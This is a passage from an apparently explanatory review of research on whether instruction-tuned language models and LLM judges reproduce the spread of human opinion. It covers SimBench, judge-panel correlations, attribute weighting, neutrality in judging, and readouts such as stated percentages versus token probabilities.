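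The overall scores average over very different tasks. Models did best on ordinary survey questions, with the top models reaching about 60 on the OpinionQA items. They did worse on gambles and moral dilemmas. Even the best models often did worse than a uniform guess on questionnaires about manipulative attitudes and conspiracy beliefs, and on ratings of how funny a joke is. Hu and colleagues suspect that training a chatbot to be helpful and harmless makes it bad at predicting people who hold disapproved views. That explanation fits the results on conspiracy beliefs better than the results on jokes. The joke ratings matter more here because rating a text for quality is close to what a language-model judge does.

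Across eight models, SimBench scores correlated strongly with scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning (r = 0.94), and less strongly with scores on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the reply they prefer (r = 0.71). Eight models is a small sample, but the comparison gives a reason not to choose a judge by its popularity with users.

### Instruction tuning and disagreement

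SimBench's main result is about which questions instruction tuning helps with. Hu and colleagues compared 13 pairs of models, each a base model and its instruction-tuned version. They binned the questions by the normalized entropy of the human answers, which is low when people agree and high when they are divided. For each bin, they calculated how much the score changed from the base version to the tuned one.

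Tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement increased and reached zero when the normalized entropy of people's answers was around 0.8. The tuned models scored lower than their base versions on the most divisive questions. The correlation between this entropy and the gain was −0.942.

With two options, a split of about 76 to 24 already has a normalized entropy of 0.8, and the earlier 60/40 split has one of 0.97. Many contested questions are therefore in the range where tuning did not help.

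The correlation is so strong partly because it describes the averages of bins, which smooth out the much larger variation between individual questions. Hu and colleagues also ran a regression that predicted each model's total variation distance on each question from the dataset, the model, and human entropy, with separate entropy effects for base and tuned models. It explained only about 17% of the variation. Still, for each 0.1 increase in human entropy, the distance from people fell by about 0.025 for base models and rose by about 0.010 for tuned ones.

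Answers spread evenly across the options look accurate wherever people are evenly divided, so a base model can do well on divisive questions even if it can't distinguish them from questions on which people agree. The result is therefore solid evidence that tuned models understate disagreement on divisive questions, but weaker evidence that base models capture human disagreement.

### Covering every answer or finding the best one

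Hu and colleagues attribute the pattern to the different objectives of pretraining and preference training. They call pretraining "mass-covering" because it heavily penalises a model for giving a low probability to text that people actually write. They call reinforcement learning from human feedback "mode-seeking" because it penalises a model little for leaving out one of several good replies, so the model can concentrate its replies on a single peak, or mode.

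Suppose that 60% of writers continue a text with A and 40% with B. In pretraining, a language model's loss is −ln q, where q is the probability it gave to the continuation that occurred. A model that predicts 60/40 has an average loss of 0.67. A model that predicts 97/3 has an average loss of 1.42, more than twice as much, because it gives B a probability of only 3% and so has a large loss whenever B occurs.

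Now suppose that preference training gives A a reward of 0.6 and B a reward of 0.4, to reflect the same split among raters. A model that answers A 60% of the time earns 0.52 on average, while one that always answers A earns 0.60. Reward alone therefore favours dropping B altogether. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model, and then the best distribution is

q(answer) ∝ p(answer) × exp(reward / β)

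where p is the original model's probability and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the original model was at 60/40, a strong penalty (β = 0.5) moves it only to 69/31. A weak one (β = 0.05) moves it to about 99/1. The same raters, with the same 40% minority, can thus produce a mildly or an extremely overconfident model.

In this small example, the reward causes all the concentration, because a model with two possible answers can match its target exactly. Mode-seeking increases the concentration when the model cannot match its target, which is more likely with long replies that could take many forms.

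The theory describes what a tuned model answers, whereas Hu and colleagues asked tuned models in SimBench to estimate other people's answers. The theory can explain the SimBench results only if a model's tendency to concentrate on one reply carries over into the percentages it writes. That may well happen, but the theory does not show it.

The scores for successive versions of OLMo 2, an openly published family of models, also fit the theory imperfectly. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 13.83 as a base model, −20.54 after training on example replies, and 9.42 after training on preferences. With 32 billion parameters, the three scores were 15.90, 11.28 and 19.80. Training on examples uses the same mass-covering kind of objective as pretraining, yet both models' scores fell at that step and rose after preference training. The smallest version, with 7 billion parameters, got worse at both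 steps. These scores combine questions on which people agree with questions that divide them, and the base models were scored on token probabilities while the later versions were scored on stated percentages. The results don't refute the theory, but preference training was evidently not the only step that could lower the score.

Another comparison supports the idea that the kind of further training matters. Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 that its developers trained on people's choices in psychology experiments. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 8.54, compared with 1.21 for the base model and 16.56 for the instruction-tuned version. Like a base model, Centaur did better as people disagreed more, while the instruction-tuned version did best where people agreed. Further training does not have to make a model worse on divisive questions, at least if the training data preserve the variety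 of people's choices.

### The mediation analysis

Hu and colleagues tried to separate the benefits of instruction tuning from the harm done by reduced spread. They used mediation analysis, which divides an effect into the part that passes through a third variable, called the mediator, and the part that does not. Their mediator was the entropy of the model's answers.

Their calculation uses two regressions, both of which control for human entropy, the dataset and the model family. The first estimates that tuning lowers the model's normalized entropy by 0.11. The second estimates how the SimBench score depends on tuning and model entropy together. A one-unit increase in entropy goes with a score 15.60 points higher when tuning is held fixed, and tuning goes with a score 6.46 points higher when entropy is held fixed.

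Multiplying the drop in entropy by its effect on the score gives the indirect effect, a loss of 1.74 points (1.72 from the rounded figures). The direct effect is a gain of 6.46 points, so the total effect is a gain of 4.72. This explains how tuned models can have the best overall scores even though tuning reduces spread.

The figures are consistent with two opposing effects, and the estimated loss roughly indicates the average drop in score associated with reduced spread. They do not establish that lower entropy caused the loss, because nobody varied the models' entropy while keeping everything else the same. Some other consequence of tuning could have lowered both the entropy and the score. A more direct test would spread a single tuned model's answers more evenly across the options and change nothing else.

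The direct effect is what remains after accounting for entropy. Hu and colleagues say it probably comes from better instruction following, but their analysis did not measure instruction following. They took base models' answers from token probabilities and tuned models' answers from stated percentages, so the 6.46 points may also include the advantage of asking for percentages.

The regressions apply the same effect of entropy, 15.60 points per unit, to every question. But more entropy should help on questions that divide people and hurt on those where nearly everybody agrees. The loss of 1.74 points, averaged over all of SimBench, is therefore a poor estimate of the loss on contested questions, which is probably larger.

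### Named groups

SimBench also tested whether models could predict the answers of narrower groups. Hu and colleagues compared each model's score for a group with its score for the general population on the same question. All five leading models they examined did worse on the groups. The average drop ranged from 1.27 points for DeepSeek-V3 to 4.61 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extra reasoning.

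The penalty was largest, at 9.91 points, for groups defined by how religious people are or how often they practise. It was 4.97 for political affiliation or ideology and 4.83 for religious affiliation, but only 1.50 for age and 1.24 for gender. The large penalty for religiosity fits the weakness on religious opinion in the Asian surveys, though the two studies used different models and measures.

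These figures are closer to a worst case than to a typical one, because Hu and colleagues picked the questions on which groups differed most. When religious and non-religious people answer a question alike, leaving out religion adds little error to a model's predictions. Still, a developer who cares about a group usually cares about the questions on which that group differs from everyone else.

### Newer models

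The published SimBench scores are for models from the first half of 2025 or earlier. Results for more recent models come from other tests and are not comparable with SimBench scores.

*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) compared simulated participants with real ones in 15 social science studies. The four general-purpose models tested, among them GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, underestimated how much people in the same experimental condition differ from one another. Their errors in the distribution of responses were between 0.125 and 0.164 on a normalized scale, compared with 0.076 for Chiron, the model the study introduces. The general-purpose models also exaggerated the effects of the experiments. In comparisons where real people showed no effect, these models correctly showed none only two to five times, while Chiron did so 14 times. Too little variation among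 simulated participants makes small differences between conditions look like real effects.

*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports results that look better. On opinion surveys, Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 came within an average total variation distance of 0.0616 and 0.0607, respectively, of the human distributions. Both had examples in their prompts, which makes the task easier than SimBench. The study also shows that the distance can be low without much insight into groups, since using the national figure gave a distance of 0.0556 on a separate set of questions.

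Recent models can thus come close to human distributions in favourable conditions, but more capable models still tend to understate how much opinion varies. Researchers still use the older datasets for such tests. *Wrong Together* (2026), for instance, asks six models questions from GlobalOpinionQA and compares their answer distributions with people's, using a margin of 0.15 in total variation distance.

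### The multiple-choice objection

A model may assign a probability of 0.9 to the letter B because of the answer printed next to it, because of the letter itself, or because that option comes second. *The Average Patient* (2026), a study of simulated psychiatric patients, cites Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2024) for the finding that models' survey answers follow the order and labels of the options. If so, the surveys partly measure how models respond to the layout of the question.

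The format can also make a model give an opinion it would not otherwise give. Durmus and colleagues asked their model whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, and it assigned 67.3% probability to "Depends on the situation". When it wrote out a reply, it chose that option but added that, as an AI system, it had no personal beliefs on the matter. The token probabilities for the options do not capture that disclaimer. The models in OpinionQA likewise chose the refusal option as rarely as 1 to 2% of the time, although developers encourage tuned models not to take sides on contentious issues.

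The result may depend on small choices in how the test is designed. Shankar and colleagues cite Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), who found that alignment scores could reverse with the format of the prompt and the selection of questions. Durmus and colleagues warn that the survey questions they used were not designed for language models, and that the answers may not measure the same thing in a model as in a person.

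Santurkar and colleagues had already addressed part of the objection by repeating their analysis with different prompt templates and option orders. Their findings held. A preference for particular answer letters is therefore unlikely to have produced the overall pattern, but it could still have affected the results for individual questions.

Shuffling the options can hide a model's bias toward a particular position. Suppose a model always picks the first of two options. If a researcher shows each option first half the time and combines the answers, the model appears to be split 50/50. On a question that divides people evenly, it would get a perfect score for spread without having responded to the content. Researchers need to look at the answers for each order separately before combining them.

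In SimBench, even a base model with half a billion parameters put about 98% of its probability on the answer letters it was offered. So the models use the format, but their choice of letter may not depend on the content of the answers. The percentages stated by tuned models are better evidence, because the model gives a figure for every option instead of choosing a letter. *BehaviorBench* (2026), a test of models on behavioural science tasks, also found that most general-purpose models came closer to human distributions when they stated percentages than when researchers sampled many individual answers. The order of the options could still influence the percentages, but a preference for certain positions would not by itself explain why the scores rise with model size and general knowledge.

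The objection most weakens claims about what a model would say in an ordinary conversation. Santurkar and colleagues leave open whether the liberal leaning of a tuned model's survey answers would appear in open-ended replies. The objection matters less for a language-model judge, which often has to choose between A and B. An overconfident judge's labels understate the disagreement whether the cause is an opinion, a habit from training or a preference for the letter A or B. The cause still matters for the remedy, since swapping the two replies will change the verdict of a judge that prefers the first position but not of one that prefers a particular reply.

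## Testing models as judges of text

The narrow answers that tuned models give to opinion surveys don't prove that they are narrow as judges. Judging means rating how good a text is, not giving an opinion about guns or religion, so in principle a model could have a one-sided view of the death penalty and still rate essays about it fairly. Testing whether models are narrow as judges requires texts that several people have rated.

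### Comparing judges with individual raters

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) tested 42 judges (15 off-the-shelf models and 27 adapted versions) on answers to questions in Indian languages. Its most informative data come from a benchmark about health, finance and everyday life in eight languages. Three people independently rated each of 1,182 answers, and five of the judges, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, rated the same answers. The raters scored linguistic acceptability, hallucinations (invented facts) and task quality (whether the answer meets the task's verifiable requirements).

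Researchers often compare a judge with the average of the human ratings, which makes the judge look too good. Averaging cancels some of the quirks of individual raters, so the average is easier to predict than one person's score. On task quality, the judges' correlation with one person at a time was 0.418, lower than the 0.474 between two people. Their correlation with the three-person average was 0.519, which makes them seem better than people. The table uses one-to-one comparisons throughout.

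| Rubric | Judge with judge | Person with person | Judge with person | Judge–person as a share of person–person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 | 58% |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 | 66% |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 | 88% |

On the first two rubrics, which the researchers class as subjective, the judges agreed with one another about as much as people did. That agreement alone doesn't show that the judges were as good as a human panel, because two judges that both favor long answers will agree with each other even if readers don't care about length. In some of the study's health examples, the judges gave higher scores to medically complete answers, while people cared about whether the advice was affordable and reassuring.

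The gap was wider on a second benchmark, in which judges chose the better of two answers giving medical advice. Agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.445 between judges and 0.128 between judges and people. This benchmark pooled the ratings of 15 annotators without recording who gave each one, so it is impossible to tell how well they agreed with one another. Noise in their ratings may explain some of the low agreement between judges and people. In the first benchmark, the gap was large for Bengali and almost zero for Telugu.

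These correlations measure whether a judge ranks texts as people do, not whether it reproduces a 60/40 split in opinion over a single text. Measuring such a split requires more raters per item.

### Panels of judges

If one judge is too narrow, a developer might average the judgments of several. This works well when the judges' errors are independent, because the errors then cancel, but adding more judges doesn't remove errors they share.

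The correlations above show how much a panel could gain. If a judge correlates with a person at r, and judges correlate with one another at c, then the average of k judges correlates with a person at

r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)c)

As k grows, this approaches r/√c. The next table shows the formula applied to the published averages for the judges and for people, with the members of each group treated as interchangeable.

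| Correlation with one further person | One judge | Five judges | Unlimited judges | One person | Five people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Hallucinations | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| Task quality | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.62 |

Five people's ratings would predict another person's rating better than those of any number of these model judges. Adding judges gives a more precise estimate of what their ratings have in common, which on the subjective rubrics is only loosely related to what people's ratings have in common.

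Mukherjee and colleagues go further and conclude that no ensemble of these judges would match even one held-out person on either subjective rubric. They extrapolate from panels of up to five judges by assuming that each new judge's contribution shrinks by a constant factor. Averages of correlated scores usually keep improving for longer than this assumption allows, and the formula for such averages puts a large panel slightly above one person on hallucinations. The claim is therefore too strong for that rubric, though matching one person is an easy standard for a large panel.

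Choosing judges from different companies may not make their judgments much more independent. On the medical benchmark, the three most similar pairs of judges each came from different developers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found the same problem in a panel of nine judges from seven model families, which labelled 1,000 of the ChaosNLI items drawn from MNLI. He counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with the majority of the 100 human raters. The errors of two judges correlated at 0.391 on average, so by a standard formula the nine votes were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent ones. The panel matched the human majority on 72.0% of items, and its best member did so on 71.8%. Nine independent judges with the same error rates would have matched it on about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer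 than one such item. Established methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting.

Kohli's measure concerns the majority label, while *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* measured the spread itself. It compared each label's share among 32 judges with its share among the 100 human labels, and expressed the panel's error as the number of people whose labels would estimate the human shares equally well. The 32 judges were worth about 2.3 people on the MNLI items, 3.8 on the SNLI items, 3.4 on a task of choosing the more plausible explanation, and 1.5 on toxic comments. Adding more judges of the same kind would raise the first three figures only to about 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7.

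In panels of five or seven judges, replacing one or two of the most accurate judges with individually weaker ones brought the panel somewhat closer to the human distribution, because the strongest models largely duplicated each other. Asking one judge repeatedly gives even less variety than a panel. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that a judge repeated its own verdict 86% of the time, while different judges agreed 76% of the time.

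A panel that disagrees too rarely could still be useful if it disagreed about the same items as people. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, tested something close to this with 17 small open models and 1,600 news summaries that eight people had rated. They fitted a statistical model that predicts each rating from the quality of the summary, the strictness of the rater and the aspect being rated. They then measured the gap between actual and predicted ratings, which tends to be larger when raters disagree. Judges and people ranked the summaries in a moderately similar order (a rank correlation of 0.371), but how erratic the judges' ratings were on an item was almost unrelated to how erratic people's ratings were (0.089). With only the larger judges and the expert human raters, the first correlation rose to 0.688 and the second stayed low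 at 0.092. Disagreement among judges is therefore a poor guide to which items need human raters.

### What judges notice and what they value

Judges sometimes choose different winners. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked whether judges disagree because they notice different things in a text or because they value them differently. They gave 21 judges 50,013 pairs of responses and asked which response in each pair was better overall. They separately asked which response had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, specificity or humour, showing each pair in both orders.

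Even when two judges chose different winners, they agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. For example, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two home-workout plans. All 19 found plan B more specific, and the 18 that answered consistently about insight all found plan A more insightful.

The 85.9% figure somewhat overstates the agreement. Cao and colleagues counted a comparison only if each judge gave the same answer in both orders, which removes many doubtful cases. Agreement also fell to 64.2% on factual accuracy and 66.0% on whether the final answer was correct, where chance is roughly 50%.

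To measure what judges value, the researchers predicted each judge's verdicts from its attribute judgments:

P(the judge prefers A) = σ(b + Σ wᵢdᵢ)

Here dᵢ records which response has more of attribute i, wᵢ is the weight of that attribute, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a probability. Suppose plan A is more insightful (d = 1) and plan B is more specific (d = −1), with b = 0. A judge with weights of 1 for insight and 0.5 for specificity prefers A with probability 0.62, while a judge with those weights reversed prefers A with probability 0.38, even though the values of d are the same for both. In the real data, each judge's weights were stable when the researchers refitted them on a different part of the data, but the weights varied between judges. One version of Google's Gemma weighted following instructions above correctness, and another weighted empathy above correctness.

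People may disagree for the same reason. In 21 cases, seven human raters agreed on 92.8% of attribute comparisons but only 57.6% of overall verdicts. Cao and colleagues picked these cases by hand, so the results show only that this pattern can occur.

Developers can change a judge's priorities without retraining the model. Cao and colleagues kept the attribute judgments fixed and fitted new weights to each dataset's reference labels. Average agreement with those labels on unseen pairs rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved. The average gain was about four percentage points when one dataset with obvious differences in style was excluded. With 256 labels per dataset, reweighting worked better than fine-tuning for all four judges compared, although fine-tuning did better for three of the four with all the labels.

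Reweighting makes a judge agree more often with a single reference verdict per pair, which is different from reproducing a split in opinion. If some people want detail and others want brevity, a single set of weights still favours one side or compromises between them. Fitting separate weights to each group and combining the verdicts in proportion to group size might preserve the split, but the study did not test this.

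### Balanced answers and one-sided verdicts

Chatbots often give balanced answers to contested questions. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) tested whether they are also balanced as judges, using questions that have two defensible answers. The researchers took moral dilemmas, puzzles about causation, political controversies, unsolved scientific problems and social norms from existing datasets, and had a model generate 100 questions of taste, such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. Where individual human answers were available, they generally kept only questions on which no more than 70% of people chose the same answer. For the rest, they relied on the original datasets' descriptions or their own judgment to decide whether people disagree.

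They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same questions in different roles:

- **Answering:** The model could agree, disagree or call the question debatable.
- **Judging:** The model compared two short essays, one for each side, and could declare a tie. In another version, it scored each essay from 0 to 10, and equal scores counted as neutral.
- **Debating:** Two copies of a model argued for three rounds, and a third copy chose a winner or declared a tie.

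The models were far less neutral when they compared essays than when they answered directly. On controversial questions, each model's share of neutral responses was 79 to 96 percentage points lower. Debate also reduced neutrality on most kinds of question. Scoring essays one at a time had mixed effects. On ambiguous language items, it made four of the five models more neutral because both essays often got the same score.

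The change of task explains part of this. Answering "debatable" describes the question, while comparing essays requires deciding which is better written and argued. Radharapu and colleagues found in the transcripts that judges prioritized reasoning and presentation. When the researchers replaced the essays with one-word answers, GPT-4o gave both answers very low scores and became extremely neutral. Even when answering directly, GPT-4o often picked a side if it had no explicit neutral option.

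The researchers nevertheless suspect that judges have stances of their own, because the rate of ties depended on the judge and barely on which models debated. Claude 3.5 Haiku declared ties in 8 to 11% of debates, and Llama 3.1 8B in 62 to 65%. These rates show that models differ in how readily they declare a tie. To show that a judge favours one side of a question, the researchers would have to check that the same side keeps winning when essay quality changes.

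A tie also differs from a split in human opinion. If 70% of people favour one side, a judge that always declares a tie doesn't reflect that majority. On the items with human answers, more decisive judges were further from the human distribution, but this result is almost guaranteed when the benchmark keeps only divided questions.

Some judges decline to take a side too often. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) allowed models to answer "Unknown/Hard to Say". For most models, the most common mismatch with an individual annotator was giving this answer when the person had taken a side. The available options can therefore make a judge's answers too certain or not certain enough.

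### Reasoning before the verdict

Developers often tell a judge to reason before it gives a verdict. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether this helps a model recognise disagreement. The study used pairs of chatbot replies from HelpSteer2 and posts that people had labelled for hate speech or emotion. In the main comparison, the models estimated what share of annotators would choose a label, so the results are about those estimates and not the models' own verdicts.

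The researchers compared chat models that answered immediately, the same models told to think step by step, and models from the DeepSeek-R1 family. Developers train reasoning models like R1 with reinforcement learning on problems whose final answers a program can check, such as math problems.

On items that strongly divided annotators, step-by-step thinking beat immediate answers in 70% of matched comparisons. The R1 models beat the chat models in only 18%. For the chatbot replies, with no examples in the prompt, the average distance from the human shares was 0.202 for step-by-step thinking, 0.240 for R1 and 0.272 for immediate answers. Forcing the R1 models to think for longer rarely helped.

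R1 did better than immediate answers in that example, so reasoning itself was probably not the problem. Ni and colleagues read 40 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 and its chat counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, gave different predictions. In 85% of them, R1's responses focused on the labelling guidelines and treated them as rules everyone would apply the same way, while V3's took people's different backgrounds into account. Training on problems with one right answer could cause this, but 40 cases is a small sample and newer reasoning models may behave differently.

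None of the methods did well on the divided items. The researchers had selected items on which the minority made up between a third and a half of annotators, so a fixed guess of 50/50 could never be wrong by more than 0.167. All three methods had a larger average error than that in every dataset. The models still put too much weight on one side, or favored the wrong side, even though the prompt told them to consider disagreement. In Kohli's panel, the judges' errors remained correlated even when they reasoned step by step.

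### Rubrics with a checkable answer

On many tasks, language-model judges agree with people almost as well as people agree with each other. The 88% result for task quality is one example. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), judges and human annotators decided whether a chatbot's response committed a particular violation listed in a written rubric. Kappa was 0.71 between the judge and people and 0.76 between people. In *The Culture Within* (2026), two model judges received a documented cultural norm and decided whether a response followed it. Each agreed with about 86% of the human labels.

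These studies are good evidence that a model can apply a standard someone else has written, but they don't test whether people accept that standard. An annotator who thinks a norm is outdated can still confirm that a response follows it. Whoever chose the norm has already settled the contested question of which norm to apply, so a high score on these tasks cannot justify using the judge to decide which norm people prefer.

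Judges can be unreliable even when a rubric asks about facts. They reached only 66% of the human level on hallucinations, and in *JudgeProfile* they disagreed more about factual accuracy than about most other attributes. In the study of news summaries, judges' ratings were unusually erratic on whether a summary was consistent with its source article, even though a reader can check this. For consistency, 74.7% of items counted as hard for the judges and 50.8% as hard for people. A judge also has to be able to make the check, and the small models in that study may not have been.

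Human ratings can help distinguish checkable rubrics from subjective ones before any judge is run. Mukherjee and colleagues calculated how many independent patterns of disagreement their three raters showed, out of a maximum of three. The figure was about 2.1 for task quality, the study's only checkable rubric, and 2.4 for the subjective rubrics. However, it didn't predict which subjective ratings the judges would get most wrong.

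### Signs of a narrow judge

To find out whether a judge is too narrow, a developer needs a sample of the actual texts, rated separately by at least three people from the intended population. The developer can hold out one person and compare both that person's ratings and the judge's with those of the others. If the judge does clearly worse than the held-out person, it is missing something that people share. When Mukherjee and colleagues halved the number of items in their test of whether judges beat chance, the result changed, so a few dozen texts are unlikely to be enough.

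The spread of a judge's scores is quick to check, and a narrow spread is a warning sign. On the Indian-language benchmark, the standard deviation of the judges' scores was only 69 to 78% of a typical person's. But a wide spread doesn't show that a judge agrees with people. On the medical benchmark, fine-tuning three models raised the same ratio from 32% to 107%, and the models then used the whole scale. Their correlation with people rose only from 0.08 to 0.13, so they still ranked the answers very differently from people.

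To test whether a judge captures the spread of opinion on individual texts, the developer can collect more ratings for some of them and separate the texts that divide people from those that don't. A judge that is equally certain about both groups can't tell them apart. This check matters most for instruction-tuned judges, whose ratings had an entropy of 0.274 in the study by Occhipinti and colleagues, against 0.919 for base models. The test should include a tie option, and the developer should separately examine the verdicts for each order of the two responses.

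Unanimous verdicts on divided items are the clearest sign that a panel of model judges does not reproduce the spread of human opinion. Nine people drawn at random from a population that splits 60/40 would all agree about one time in a hundred. Kohli drew two-thirds of his 1,000 items from the medium and high ranges of human disagreement. His nine judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000, and 29 of those unanimous verdicts contradicted the human majority.

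## Asking the model to state the distribution

A judge that votes for reply A every time may still have information about the people who would choose B. One way to get this information is to ask the judge what percentage of people would choose each reply, instead of counting its votes.

Researchers use three main readouts, or ways of getting a distribution from a model. The survey tests used two of them, token probabilities and stated percentages. In the third, called a sequence, the model writes 30 option letters in a row (starting, for example, ABBBAABD), as if 30 members of a group had answered, and the researcher counts how often each letter appears.

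### A coin with a known bias

Meister and colleagues compared token probabilities, generated sequences and stated percentages as readouts of a model's distribution in a 2024 preprint, published at the NAACL conference in 2025. They first told GPT-4 a coin's probability of landing heads and asked it to simulate a flip. If the prompt gave heads a probability of 70%, the model should have assigned the token "H" a probability of 0.7. GPT-4's token probabilities were far from the bias in the prompt, but its sequences of flips and stated percentages were much closer.

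This test is very easy for stated percentages, since the model only has to repeat a number from the prompt. The failure of the token probabilities is more informative, because it can't be explained by the model not knowing that number.

A sequence of 30 flips also differs from 30 separate flips. GPT-4's probability of heads changed from one position in the sequence to the next, so the flips were not independent draws from one distribution. When a model writes a sequence, its input includes the letters it has already written, which may stop it from writing the more likely letter 30 times. A judge that rates the same pair of replies in 30 separate runs does not have its earlier verdicts as input.

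### The readouts on real questions

Meister and colleagues then asked five instruction-tuned models about three sets of real questions. The first was 100 contentious questions from OpinionQA, with answers from six American groups. The second was the 100 questions from GlobalOpinionQA on which countries differed most. The third was their own book-preference data, which record how likely people were to read each book. The table gives the average total variation distance from the group's answers when the prompt named the group.

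| Model | Token probabilities | Sequence of 30 | Stated percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.278 | 0.229 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.455 | 0.318 | 0.291 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.495 | 0.328 | 0.244 |
| Anthropic Haiku | not available | 0.309 | 0.254 |
| Anthropic Opus | not available | 0.325 | 0.226 |

A uniform guess had a distance of 0.363. All the token probabilities did worse, and all the sequences and stated percentages did better. The choice of readout also changed how the models ranked. GPT-4 came last of three models on token probabilities and first of the same three on stated percentages.

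Meister and colleagues conclude that earlier studies, which relied on token probabilities, underestimated how well models can describe a group's opinions. That is a fair conclusion about what models know, but it doesn't overturn OpinionQA's finding that a tuned model's own answers are far too concentrated, because token probabilities are the right way to measure what a model will answer.

GPT-4's token probabilities seem to differ from the human answers mostly because they are too concentrated. Meister and colleagues flattened each model's token probabilities by raising them to the power 1/τ and rescaling them, choosing τ to bring them as close as possible to the human answers. GPT-4's distance fell from 0.550 to 0.273, close to the result for its sequences. Llama 3's fell only from 0.495 to 0.469, so its token probabilities must have had other faults. Unlike asking the model for percentages,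 this method needs human answers to set τ.

Some of the sequences' extra error comes from their length. Like a panel of 30 people, a sequence is too short to match a distribution exactly, whichever model writes it. Length is unlikely to explain all of the extra error, because every model wrote the same number of letters, yet sequences increased the error by 9% for GPT-3.5 and 44% for Opus compared with stated percentages.

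One baseline in the preprint by Meister and colleagues is probably wrong. They report a distance of about 0.71 for a distribution that puts everything on the true top answer, and 0.700 for the book data alone. This distance equals one minus the top answer's share, so 0.700 would mean that the top answer averaged only 30%. With four options, a uniform guess could then be at most 0.15 away on average, but they report 0.223. The uniform guess is therefore the safer comparison.

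Asking for percentages also requires a model that can follow the format. Llama 3 8B gave a usable answer only 40% of the time, and two small coding models almost never did.

### Naming the group and giving examples

The prompts identified the group in one of two ways. Persona steering tells the model to answer as a member of a named group or, in this case, to estimate that group's answers. Few-shot steering adds the group's real answer distributions on five similar questions. Meister and colleagues left out near-duplicates of the target question so that the model could not copy the answer.

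| Dataset | Uniform guess | GPT-4, persona | GPT-4, few-shot | Opus, persona | Opus, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | 0.381 | 0.181 | 0.179 | 0.238 | 0.146 |
| GlobalOpinionQA | 0.486 | 0.319 | 0.237 | 0.275 | 0.208 |
| Books | 0.223 | 0.248 | 0.208 | 0.285 | 0.207 |

These distances are for stated percentages. Few-shot steering did better than persona steering in every row, though GPT-4 gained almost nothing on OpinionQA. For the sequences, few-shot steering was significantly better for every model except GPT-3.5. One reason is that personas lead models to stereotype. Models simulating Democrats assigned a 13% chance to the answer "very unlikely" to read a book, but 33% of real Democrats chose it. Few-shot examples greatly reduced this error.

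A model may not use what it has learned about a group's opinions if the prompt doesn't name the group. Without a named group, GPT-4's stated percentages on OpinionQA were 0.400 away from the groups' answers, slightly worse than a uniform guess. The six groups differ from one another, but probably not by enough to explain a rise from 0.181 to 0.400. Perhaps the prompt didn't make clear whose answers to estimate, or the model treated the question as a request for its own opinion.

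Of the three datasets, the book ratings are the closest to judging, because people rated a text and not a policy. Stated percentages also did worst on this dataset. With persona steering, all five models did worse than a uniform guess, and with examples, the best model beat it by less than 0.02.

Noise in the reference explains part of this, because each book had only about 18 ratings per group. If 30 draws give an average error of 0.115, then 18 give about 0.15, so even a perfect prediction would have scored around 0.15 on the books. That is only a little better than the uniform guess, but the models with personas did not improve on the uniform guess at all.

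### People as pollsters

Meister and colleagues gave the same task to crowdworkers for OpinionQA and the books, with four people estimating how a group would answer each question. Their average distance was 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4's stated percentages, 0.219 for Opus and 0.259 for GPT-3.5. A uniform guess on these two datasets averages 0.302.

The best models therefore estimated opinion somewhat better than an ordinary person without access to the data. Meister and colleagues do not find this encouraging, because people are known to misjudge the opposing party's views, and nobody would accept a survey in which respondents guessed what others think. In this experiment, though, people did not estimate their own group's opinions significantly better than another group's.

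Human guesses help show whether a task is hard in itself. People given persona instructions had an error of 0.27 to 0.28 on the books, also worse than a uniform guess. On OpinionQA, their error was 0.30 to 0.32, well below that of a uniform guess but far above GPT-4's 0.181.

### Describing a distribution without sampling from it

Stating the desired proportions of votes in the prompt did not make GPT-4o answer in those proportions. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) tested this in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, using 200 separate calls for each instruction. When they asked for A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, the model answered A every time. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to B. When they asked for options 1 and 5 equally often and never 2, 3 or 4, it always chose 1.

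The model was no better at choosing at random when it had no target to match. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of calls. When the prompt ruled out 42, it gave 37 in 52% of calls.

Raising the temperature, a setting that flattens the token probabilities before the model samples from them, does not solve the problem. For some targets, the log-probabilities of the top two answers differed by more than 14, which makes the favoured answer over a million times as likely as the other. To get a 70/30 split from a difference of 14, a developer would need a temperature T at which

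14 / T = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85

That gives a temperature of about 17, while OpenAI's interface allows a maximum of 2.

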